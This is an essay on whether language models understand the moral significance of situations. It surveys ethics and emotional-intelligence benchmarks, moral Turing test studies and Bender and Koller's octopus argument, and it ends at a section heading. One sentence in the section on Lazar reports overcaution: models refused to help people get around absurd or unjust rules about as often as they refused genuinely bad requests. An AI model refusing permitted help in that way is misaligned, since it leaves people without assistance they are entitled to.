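# Whether language models understand the significance of the situations described to them, and what evaluations can show

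## What the tests ask, and what "understanding" could mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing these models on ethics, usually by giving a model a short written description of a situation, called a vignette, and grading its reply. The vignette might concern an injury, a broken promise or a friend in distress. Models now often score well, but people disagree about what the scores show. A model may grasp why an injury matters, or it may only have learned what people tend to write about injuries. This matters because people already take medical and workplace dilemmas to these systems, and companies increasingly let them act without anyone checking each step.

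Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which covers several different abilities. An invented vignette helps to pull them apart:

> On a Tuesday afternoon Marta is walking back to her office in a green raincoat, carrying a coffee. By the bus stop a man of about seventy is sitting on the pavement with his back against the bakery wall. One of his shoes is off, and that foot points sideways. A radio is playing in the bakery. Three people are waiting for the bus. Marta's meeting starts in four minutes.

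Someone who reads this might do any of six things:

1. Follow the literal content: know that the raincoat is green and that three people are at the bus stop.
2. Pick out what matters. The foot does, and so probably does the man's age. The raincoat and the radio don't.
3. Judge how much it matters, which here means setting a badly injured foot against a late arrival at a meeting.
4. Say why: he is probably in pain, he can't get far by himself, and stopping would cost Marta very little.
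5. Act accordingly. Marta could stop, or phone for an ambulance. A language model acts mostly through words, so for a model this might mean bringing up the man when the user had asked about something else.
6. Feel concern for him.

People can have some of these without the others. A bystander can walk past and correctly explain that evening why he should have stopped. A paramedic on the ninth call of a shift may do everything right and feel very little. A small child may cry at the sight of the foot and not know what to do. So a test that shows one of the six in a model isn't necessarily evidence of the rest.

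*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) uses the term moral sensitivity for the ability to identify which facts of a case deserve attention when one forms a moral judgement. These facts are morally relevant features, meaning aspects of the situation that should bear on what one does. Marta's position changes a good deal if one of the three people at the bus stop has already phoned for an ambulance, but the vignette leaves this open. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats recognising what further information one would need as a separate skill, one of five that make up moral competence. The other four are identifying the relevant features, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, and combining the reasons into an overall judgement. These five skills overlap heavily with the middle of the list above, but they leave out action and feeling, the two abilities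 that people argue about most.

Language models get whatever they have of these abilities from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuations more likely. Later, people compare the model's replies and choose the better ones, and further adjustments make similar replies more common. Training therefore exposes the model to a vast number of accounts of people getting hurt and of how others reacted, and strongly pushes it towards replies that seem considerate to human readers. The training text probably also includes many of the published ethics tests, along with commentary on the answers.

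### The test formats

In the simplest format, the model gives a verdict. A tester might write, "Marta stepped over a man with a broken ankle and went to her meeting. Was this wrong?" The model replies "wrong" or "not wrong", and a program compares the reply with a stored answer. A tester can run thousands of these items in an afternoon. But in rewriting the scene, the tester has already done much of the interpretation that a reader would have to do. The tester has named a broken ankle instead of describing the foot, left out the radio, and chosen the phrase "stepped over", which implies a judgement.

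In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two courses of action, such as "Case 1: Marta phones for an ambulance and arrives late. Case 2: Marta goes to her meeting and phones from there." Dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit use this layout, and so does the MoralChoice dataset, which MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes as treating models like survey respondents. The format lets a tester set one consideration against another, which is hard to do by asking for a plain verdict. However, the answers can depend on details that have little to do with ethics. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change them.

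Kilov and colleagues used a more demanding format. Given the full vignette about Marta, the model would have to name the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one counts, reach an overall judgement and identify what further information would help. A sensible reply might give 55 points to the foot, 25 to the fact that nobody seems to be helping, 10 to the man's age and 10 to the meeting. Because there is no stored answer to compare this with, Kilov and colleagues showed pairs of replies to people recruited online and asked which was better on each of the five skills. This tests picking out, weighting and explaining features far more directly than a verdict can. However, the model can infer from the request that there are morally relevant features to find.

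Other tests let the model reason freely and then mark its reasoning against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The question could be as open as "What should Marta do, and why?" The rubric might give credit for realising that the man may be unable to stand and for wondering whether someone has already called for help, and deduct credit for telling Marta to haul him to his feet. MoReBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, works this way. As MINT Lab points out, this suits dilemmas with more than one defensible conclusion, since two answers that disagree can both score well. However, somebody has to think of the points beforehand, so a model gets no credit for a good point that nobody thought to include.

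Related tests use emotional scenarios. Suppose the man laughs, says he does this every week, and won't look at Marta. Is he most likely feeling amusement, embarrassment, anger or boredom? According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), EmoBench items take this form, with a short vignette followed by a question and four possible answers. Some ask what a person feels and why, and others ask which response would help. More recent tests are less like exams. In EQ-Bench 3, according to *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), the model role-plays relationship conflicts or workplace mediation over several turns.

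*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), one of this family of tests, bears directly on the six abilities. It collected 200 real conversations between people and models, in which the people recorded, turn by turn, how they felt and which replies they would have preferred. It then ranked eleven models on several tasks. A model's rank at recognising emotions was a poor predictor of its rank for the quality of its replies. With only eleven models, the degree of independence is uncertain. Still, the result is what we would expect if reading a person's state and responding well to it are separate abilities in models, as they seem to be in people.

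In the last format, harm comes up during some other task. Marta asks a model to write a short message telling her colleagues she'll be a few minutes late, and pastes in her notes on the walk back, which mention the man. She doesn't ask about him. The tester checks whether the reply mentions him. An early test of roughly this kind, Jiminy Cricket, has software agents play text adventure games in which researchers have labelled the moral character of the available actions. The agent encounters opportunities to hurt someone while trying to advance in the game.

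This last format is the closest to how people encounter moral problems in ordinary life. Because it tests noticing and acting together, its failures are hard to interpret. If the model writes only a polite note about lateness, it may have missed the foot, or it may have noticed the foot and kept to the job it was given.

### How one item was made: the ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which influenced many later tests. It covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, mostly in the verdict format. The researchers worked to stop models from scoring well for bad reasons.

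A contributor would write a short scenario and then a near-copy with a small change that reversed the verdict. An invented example is "I moved the injured man's shoe so that nobody would trip on it" and "I moved the injured man's shoe so that he couldn't find it". A model that reacts only to the word "injured", or to touching other people's belongings, will give both the same answer and get one wrong. Other people then relabelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four out of five agreed. They also removed items that a model could solve from stray verbal cues.

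The scoring was also strict in several parts of the dataset, where a model gets credit for a group of related items only if it answers all of them correctly. If a group has four items with two possible answers each, random guessing gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, whereas it would score 50% on average if each item were marked separately.

These precautions make a high score on ETHICS more meaningful, but the agreement rule excludes anything people seriously dispute, so the benchmark tests only settled judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only to assess a model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality", which is a much smaller claim than understanding. Most of the items are also only a sentence or two long, so nearly every word is relevant and a model has little chance to show that it can ignore irrelevant details. We also can't infer much about current systems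 from the original results. Hendrycks and colleagues trained most of the models on labelled examples from the dataset before testing them, which was normal practice at the time, and the items have been public for six years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### What 69 studies measured

*Beyond Verdicts* is the most useful overview of the field. Snoswell and colleagues searched for papers between March and July 2025 and found 69 that had tested language models on ethics since 2020. Almost half of these (34) came out in 2024.

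Almost all the papers (96%) used fixed test items, in sets ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variations on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. Only two papers let the situation change in response to what the model did. Artificial dilemmas appeared in 54% of the papers, and 20% used real cases, such as personal conflicts that people had posted online. All but one of the papers collected verdicts, and 75% compared the model's judgements with a reference answer from sources such as paid online workers or experts.

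Much less work went into the other abilities. About 33% of the papers tested moral sensitivity in some way, and only three (4%) tested whether a model can tell that it lacks information it needs. About 39% assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, but none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

The 33% figure should be read alongside another conclusion from Snoswell and colleagues, that practically every paper presented its cases with the important facts already picked out, with Jiminy Cricket the one possible exception. The two findings are compatible because a tester can change one fact in a tidy vignette and see whether the verdict changes, which reveals something about sensitivity, without asking the model to find that fact among many irrelevant ones. Whether a vignette is tidy enough to count as pre-packaged is partly a matter of opinion.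 All three researchers also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, which proposes a remedy for this problem, so they came to the question with a view. The survey's counts of fixed items and reference answers depend less on opinion.

The survey's search ended in July 2025, and much has been published since, including MoReBench and AttuneBench, which both give weight to things other than a correct verdict. But *Position* (2026), a review from August 2026, again lists limited attention to identifying morally relevant features among the main gaps in existing evaluations, along with too little testing of intermediate reasoning steps.

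### Performance and competence

Most of these tests measure moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, for whatever reason. Moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The distinction comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, who adapted it from linguistics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Noam Chomsky had separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

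The difference shows up when the facts change. May's university gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Similarly, moving Marta's case to Wednesday changes nothing, but if the man's foot is straight and he is shaking a pebble out of his shoe, she can walk on without doing anything wrong. A model with moral competence would change its answer for the pebble but not for the day. A model that only performs well might do the same on familiar examples but fail on unfamiliar ones, which is why Haas and colleagues want new test items with relevant and irrelevant details that testers can swap in and out.

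Kilov and colleagues define "competence" differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which emphasizes conduct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a stronger sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. The definition from Haas and colleagues requires less, since it doesn't mention feeling, and it has the advantage that one can at least imagine an experiment that would settle whether a model meets it.

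The main views differ on how much of this a good test result can establish. On the most generous view, consistently giving good answers across enough varied and unfamiliar cases is all there is to understanding them. Sceptics reply that models reproduce moral language without grasping what it is about, and that good answers are weak evidence of understanding because imitated moral reasoning can look just like the real thing. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Others object that understanding requires feeling, so something that has never suffered, or cannot suffer, could not understand why the man's foot matters, however well it reasoned about him. May takes a position between these. He doubts that today's systems have moral competence, thinks that later ones might, and says that the tests needed to find out do not yet exist.

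## The view that passing these tests is understanding

We usually decide whether a person understands why lying is wrong by listening to her explain it and seeing how she judges unfamiliar lies. The most generous view of good test results is that meeting the same standard is enough for a language model to count as understanding.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosophical support for this view comes from work on people. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge. Suppose a friend tells Marta that she was wrong to walk past the man by the bakery, because he was hurt and helping him would have taken very little effort. Marta trusts the friend and believes this, so she knows that she acted wrongly and why. But she may not be able to apply the reason to a different case without asking the friend again.

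Someone who understands why the act was wrong can use that reason. Hills breaks this down into six abilities, and a tester could turn each into an item for a model. The items below use Marta's vignette and a second invented case, in which Dev walks past a lost child at a station to catch his train, although another leaves ten minutes later.

| Ability | Possible test item |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong | Give the model the friend's explanation. Ask whether it would still hold if the man had only been taking a stone out of his shoe. |
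| Explain it in one's own words | Ask why Marta was wrong to walk past, and don't accept a repetition of the friend's wording. |
| Infer from the reason that the act is wrong | Say only that a man was hurt and that helping him would have cost Marta very little. Ask whether she was wrong to walk past. |
| Make the same kind of inference in a similar case | Say only that a lost child was frightened and that helping her would have cost Dev ten minutes. Ask whether he was wrong to walk past. |
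| Given that the act is wrong, find the reason | Give the whole vignette, raincoat and radio included, and say that Marta acted wrongly. Ask why. |
| Find the reason in a similar case | Do the same with a full description of the station. |

Tests in the verdict format mostly cover the step from a reason to a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues used a format that comes closer to covering the whole list, in which the model names the relevant features and explains them.

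The argument depends most on the items about Dev. A model that had merely stored the verdicts in its training text would be like Marta relying on her friend. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses the idea that people should try to gain and use moral understanding instead of depending on what others tell them. New cases distinguish a model that has memorised verdicts from one that understands. If a vignette contains ten facts and a tester can switch each one on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of it, and a model relying on memorised answers would soon run out of them.

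Hills was writing about people, so a defender of the models must also claim that anything that can reliably do these six things has the abilities, whatever it is made of. If understanding consists of these abilities, a model that has them understands. An opponent can say that the list is incomplete, or that a model's good answers don't show that it has the abilities on the list.

Some philosophers think Hills's list is incomplete even for people. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that it is too narrow and can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who has lain on a pavement with a broken ankle may grasp something about the man's position that Marta doesn't. The talk *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* starts from Hills's idea that a person with moral understanding doesn't need anyone else to tell her what is right, and argues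 that a purely intellectual account can't explain why. These objections would weaken the case for models too. However, Sliwa proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, so a defender could try to rebuild the argument on that ability instead of Hills's list.

A model could also get full marks on all six items without having to notice the man's foot unprompted.

### Lazar's claim about current models

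Experiments are needed to find out whether models have these abilities. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Seth Lazar says he thinks they largely do. Lazar is a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, and a co-author of *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*. He writes that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and that they appear to have the kind of perception that moral skill requires. He says the idea of any AI system having such competence was fanciful until about the middle of 2022.

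His conception of competence is close to Hills's and essentially the one behind the test by Kilov and colleagues. In a 2024 talk, *Evaluating the Ethical Competence of LLMs*, he denied that competence means agreeing with crowdworkers, the people researchers pay to do short tasks online.

As part of his case, Lazar invites readers to put any moral problem to one of the strongest models, and suggests that the answer will almost certainly be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. Many readers will find this true. But the person asking also judges the answer, and can easily mistake a sophisticated vocabulary for sophisticated judgement.

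The more systematic part concerns moral sensitivity. Lazar's group generated over 4,000 vignettes, kept 1,000, and had models list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat transcript, and asked for the lists again. The lists stayed much the same, except those from a very small model. Lazar says that sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart. The experiment also compares each model's answers only with its own earlier answers, so a model that picked the wrong features both times would look as steady as one that picked the right ones.

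Lazar bases his comparison with people on the earlier experiment by Kilov and colleagues, which had only twelve vignettes. Judges rated the models' analyses at least as favourably as those written by people, but the models did less well when the vignettes contained irrelevant detail. Lazar considers twelve cases too few, and he is sceptical of the judges' preferences because length and style often influence them. His comparison with the median human therefore has much weaker evidence than his claim about sensitivity under distraction, which is supported by a fairly large experiment.

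Lazar also limits the claim to analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, which he distinguishes from acting on them. He accepts, as in *Beyond Verdicts*, that a short vignette has already picked out most of the morally relevant details for the model. His group also found that models often fail to recognise when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. OpenAI's GPT models refused to help people get around absurd or unjust rules almost as often as they refused requests they had good reason to turn down.

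His findings on coherence are the hardest to reconcile with the generous view. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements in which something good increases step by step. One ladder might be larger and larger gifts to the same charity. A model then chose between each step and a set of unrelated statements. If it has settled values, it should choose the charity more often as the gift grows. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, while a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to be an assistant, scored 10%. Lazar had expected higher scores from the best models. He also notes that current models can easily justify any side of a problem. If so, a model's good explanation of why Marta was wrong is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be, since the same model might have defended her just as fluently.

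Lazar discloses funding from OpenAI and spent six months at Google DeepMind. These ties don't make him wrong, and he reports many results that are unflattering to the models, including OpenAI's.

### Moral answers that people preferred

Other groups have compared models with people more directly. In the Turing test, judges try to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version, and a variant in which judges say whose answers are morally better. The computer passes the variant if it does at least as well as the person. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both with GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

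The researchers used ten short scenarios. Five involved moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five involved breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. The researchers selected the best student answer to each scenario but used the first answer GPT-4 gave. This gave the students an advantage, which makes the result more impressive.

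The final sample was 286 American adults, recruited to be representative of the population. They saw the answers side by side, without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and compared them on ten qualities. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven, including intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. They also agreed with GPT-4's answers more often. The ratings did not differ significantly on compassion, emotionality or bias.

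The overall effect, which Aharoni and colleagues call large, measures how consistent the preference was across participants. The margins were modest. On agreement, GPT-4 won on average about two more of the ten pairs than the students. A typical participant might have sided with GPT-4 five times and with the student three times, and had no preference twice.

When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified it more than half the time. So GPT-4 passed the test of quality but was distinguishable from a person. About 70% of participants said that length and word choice differed, and GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer on average (405 characters against 324).

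The robbery pair suggests that people may have been rating the writing. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and had bad intentions from the start. GPT-4 wrote of force, intimidation and a violation of the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both condemn the robbery for much the same reasons, and almost anyone can see that it was wrong, so the writing has a lot of influence on which answer seems better. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), makes this objection in its title. Aharoni and colleagues themselves doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence, noting that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

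*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used harder dilemmas and a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in The Ethicist, a New York Times magazine column. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a separate study in the same paper, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though by small margins.

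This is better evidence than the robbery pair, because thoughtful people can disagree about the letters and the human answers came from an expert. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still objects to treating crowdworkers' average opinion as more reliable than Appiah's. A hurried reader may reject an answer because it is demanding or unexpected, though Appiah may have had good reasons for giving it. Unlike the model, a columnist also has to interest people who don't share the letter-writer's problem.

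A study by Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School and colleagues partly answers both this objection and the one about style. Scientific American reports that the judges, who included ethics experts, students and 100 people recruited online, found no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. The dilemmas were new to GPT-4, but the model had seen many of his earlier columns and, in Terwiesch's words, "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes the same precaution in a comparison over 20 dilemmas, where GPT-4 received a sample of Appiah's writing so that style wouldn't explain the ratings.

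The two teams used different models and different judges, so comparing their results can't establish that the model's lead disappears once it writes like its opponent. Even a draw with Appiah would be a striking result for GPT-4. Terwiesch himself cautions that a persuasive writer can also persuade people that the advice is ethically good.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and companies and researchers have since moved on to much stronger systems. Newer papers don't always test newer models, either. *A moral Turing test* (August 2026) used answers from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4. It found that people could identify the source of a moral justification more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and that overall they didn't agree more with justifications from one source than the other. Taken with the earlier studies, this result is consistent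 with models having gone from level with ordinary people to ahead of them, but the studies also used different scenarios and different people. For the models of 2026, the best support for the generous view is still the work from Lazar's group.

### Emotional intelligence tests

A model can't gain points on a multiple-choice test by writing well. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The figures for people come from the tests' original publications, which used samples of 112 to 200 people, mostly students.

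| What the test asks | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action would help someone in a distressing situation (STEM) | Expert judgement | 52% | 78% |
| What someone is likely to feel, or what caused a feeling (STEU) | A theory linking emotions to how people appraise events | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions a person is experiencing (GEMOK-Blends) | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
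| Which thoughts would help one manage one's own feelings at work (GECo Regulation) | A division of coping strategies into helpful and harmful | 56% | 86% |
| How to respond to another person's feelings at work (GECo Management) | Conflict-management theory | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% across the tests, and people averaged 56%. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues had already reported a similar advantage in a related kind of test in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024).

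One item resembles Marta's dilemma. A colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he calms down at the risk of being late, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and putting him off until another day. The options represent five strategies, and each is correct in four of the 20 items, so a model that always accommodated the other person would score 20%. The models scored 75%, which means that they were responding to differences between the situations.

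The answers the models matched, though, were based largely on psychological theories. A model trained on the textbooks could match them well, and a person who disagreed with the theory would lose marks. Schlegel and colleagues cautiously conclude that the models can produce answers "consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions". Some of the tests may also have been in the models' training data, because full item lists for three of them are available online. But the models' highest average score was on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright and which Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint. Leaked answers are therefore less likely to explain all of the models' success, though copyrighted material does get into training data.

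In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys. This task is closer to what Hills means by carrying an explanation to a new case. Other people compared the 105 new scenarios with the originals and found no close match for 88% of them. Then 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart, averaging 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the two sets were equally difficult.

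People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM, against 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, against 68%. The first new test was far too easy and the second much harder than the original, so these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. A low score could mean that ChatGPT-4 wrote difficult questions or that it marked wrong answers as correct. Still, people who did well on the originals tended to do well on the new tests (the average correlation was 0.46), so the new items weren't arbitrary.

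### Objections and the defenders' replies

A defender can reply that these studies have mostly different weaknesses. Style may explain why people preferred GPT-4 on robbery, but not a score on a multiple-choice test. A model may have seen the answers to a published test, which wouldn't help it with a letter to Appiah that it has never seen. I agree that a single artefact is unlikely to explain all the good results. But the multiple-choice tests are about feelings and how to handle them, and most of their items don't involve right and wrong. The claim that models surpass people at moral reasoning therefore still depends mainly on raters' preferences.

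Raters can also prefer a response that isn't correct. Lazar replies that a test of ethics shouldn't assume every dilemma has a single correct verdict. He asks whether a response is reasonable, meaning that it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. We treat human advisers in a similar way, and we have no answer key for judging Appiah's advice. This is a fair reply for hard dilemmas, but it doesn't show that raters' preferences measure good reasoning. Lazar also rejects agreement with crowdworkers as the standard, so he can't rely heavily on their preferences.

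The defender would do better to use the kind of test that Haas and colleagues want, in which testers can swap facts in and out, because nobody has to settle the dilemma. The studies by Aharoni, Dillion and Schlegel and their colleagues didn't vary the facts systematically. They show that models can give explanations people find convincing and select answers that experts endorse. Those abilities cover some of Hills's list, but the studies provide less evidence about whether models can transfer a reason from one case to another.

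The remaining objection is that a test designed for people may be less informative about a model. A person's score on an emotional intelligence test is informative because it correlates with how they behave elsewhere. As Schlegel and colleagues note, people who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. The same link may not hold in a model, and AttuneBench gives some reason to doubt it, because it found that skill at recognising emotions was a poor guide to the quality of a model's replies. A defender may answer that the test at least measures the ability to answer such questions. That is true, but it is a weaker claim that few people would dispute.

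We credit people with understanding after a short conversation but ask for more evidence from language models, which defenders often suspect is a double standard. The difference is justified because success on a few tasks is a better guide to a person's wider ability than to a machine's. For example, a person who can handle a roundabout and a hill start in a forty-minute driving test can usually handle a wet road as well, but a driverless car might complete the same test perfectly and then stop at a puddle. Defenders can accept this and ask for more tests, under harder conditions. On the generous view, once a model has done well on enough of them, it makes no sense to keep asking whether it really understands.

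## The view that models reproduce moral language without understanding it

Sceptics think it is still worth asking whether language models understand the moral language they produce. A model has processed countless sentences about injuries without meeting an injured person, so it may have learned which words go with "broken ankle" without learning anything about ankles. In *The AI ethics illusion*, an article on IBM's news site, IBM Think, the Oxford legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that what we see from these systems "is not moral reasoning". He explains that they produce the most plausible continuation of a prompt, given the statistical structure of their training text.

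This explanation is incomplete because the training goal determines which outputs the training algorithm rewards, but not how the model produces them. A model trained to predict the last line of thousands of long sums will do best if it learns to add. Similarly, working out what matters might be a good way to predict what a sensible person would write about Marta. To rule this out, a sceptic needs a reason to think that a model can't learn from text alone how to work out what matters.

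### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the best-known attempt to define the understanding that models are said to lack (NLU is natural language understanding). Bender and Koller distinguish form, which is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. For them, that is the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each match an expression with an intent. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it.

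Suppose a woman at the bus stop tells Marta, "He hasn't moved for ten minutes." The words report a fact, but the woman probably wants Marta to help. Marta can work this out from the standard meaning of the words, the scene in front of her and a guess about what the woman is thinking. A model trained only to predict text is given the words but not the speaker's intent, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text will make up for this.

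They illustrate the argument with a story. A and B, both fluent English speakers, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

This may work for small talk, because the evening chats are mostly for company and any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, since she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks, and A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.

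Bender and Koller chose an emergency because praise wouldn't help A in one. She needs instructions for using the sticks she has against a bear, and the octopus has no earlier reply from B to copy. Nor can A make a bad answer work by interpreting it charitably. Bender and Koller remark that she would now discover the deception if she lived long enough.

The same contrast applies to ethics tests. "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful" suits almost any message about an injury, just as "great job" suits almost any message about a catapult. An ethics test that a model can pass with a warm, general reply is no harder than small talk about a catapult.

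### What GPT-2 replied, and what models reply now

Bender and Koller tried the plea on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then made the task easier by giving GPT-2 the opening of a story in which Robinson shouts for help and a survivalist begins to advise him. They published the first five continuations without selecting the funniest. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In others, he told him to place the sticks over his head, or to strap them to his chest and run away. When they made Crocodile Dundee the adviser, he said, "Just hug it and die."

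Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to be mentioned with bears and sticks, but not what the words meant. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2, and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

Current chatbots can add three and five, and they answer the bear plea with sensible advice, such as backing away slowly, not running, and using the sticks to look bigger. These answers don't by themselves show that the argument has failed.

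*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, a good answer about the bear doesn't refute the principle that the story was meant to illustrate. This reading has some merit, because the octopus had only overheard two castaways, whereas a model's training text includes survival guides. People have also been discussing the plea online since 2020, so a current model was probably trained on the question itself, along with jokes about GPT-2's answers.

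However, Bender and Koller did predict that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, and that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who can connect words to the world. But if a model passes a test, a sceptic can always say that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Their discussion of translation comes close to this. They considered models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matched sentences. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

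Bender and Koller have a better defence in their definition of a language model, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from data linking text to something else, such as photographs or signs that a conversation had succeeded. Developers of current chatbots also train them on people's preferences between replies, and often on images, so the argument may not apply to them. In that case, it can't show that ChatGPT or Claude lacks understanding. A sceptic could insist that preferences are just more linguistic form, because a rater who prefers "phone an ambulance" shows the model which words people want, not what an ambulance is. That may be right, but it goes beyond what Bender and Koller argued.

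They also anticipated the reply that the octopus could keep up if it had enough text. They answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This is a good objection to memorising. But a finite model that answers new messages well must be doing something other than looking up stored pairs, and the dispute is over whether that counts as understanding.

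### Meaning as relations between concepts

One can also reject the definition of meaning, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill did in 2022 by applying conceptual role semantics to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that this theory defines a concept by its role in inference. For example, classifying something as a dog allows one to infer that it is an animal.

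On this account, "broken ankle" means what it does partly because of what follows from having one. The man probably can't walk far, he is probably in pain, and someone who could easily help has a reason to. Training text is full of such connections, and a model could learn them without ever seeing an ankle. The account seems to fit some moral concepts even better than it fits the concept of a coconut. Nobody can point to a promise, and knowing what a promise is consists largely of knowing what follows from making or breaking one. Pain is a harder case, because many people think a description of its causes and effects leaves out the most important part.

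*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* doubts that the theory applies to current models. The inferences the theory describes involve representations of the world that don't come from language, and a text-trained model starts without any. Its patterns of inference may also work quite differently from those the theory describes. The review also accepts that models can learn, through prediction alone, internal representations that track features of the world, which weakens the first objection.

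The review also discusses Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and those things. According to the review, even if this is correct, it doesn't justify attributing mental properties to the model. Words can have meaning even if their source doesn't understand them, as the words on a railway timetable do.

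So "injured" could mean the same thing when a model uses it as when Marta does, and the model could still reach its verdict because the phrase "stepped over" usually accompanies blame. To assess moral understanding, we also need to know which facts the verdict depends on.

### Delphi and the averaging of opinions

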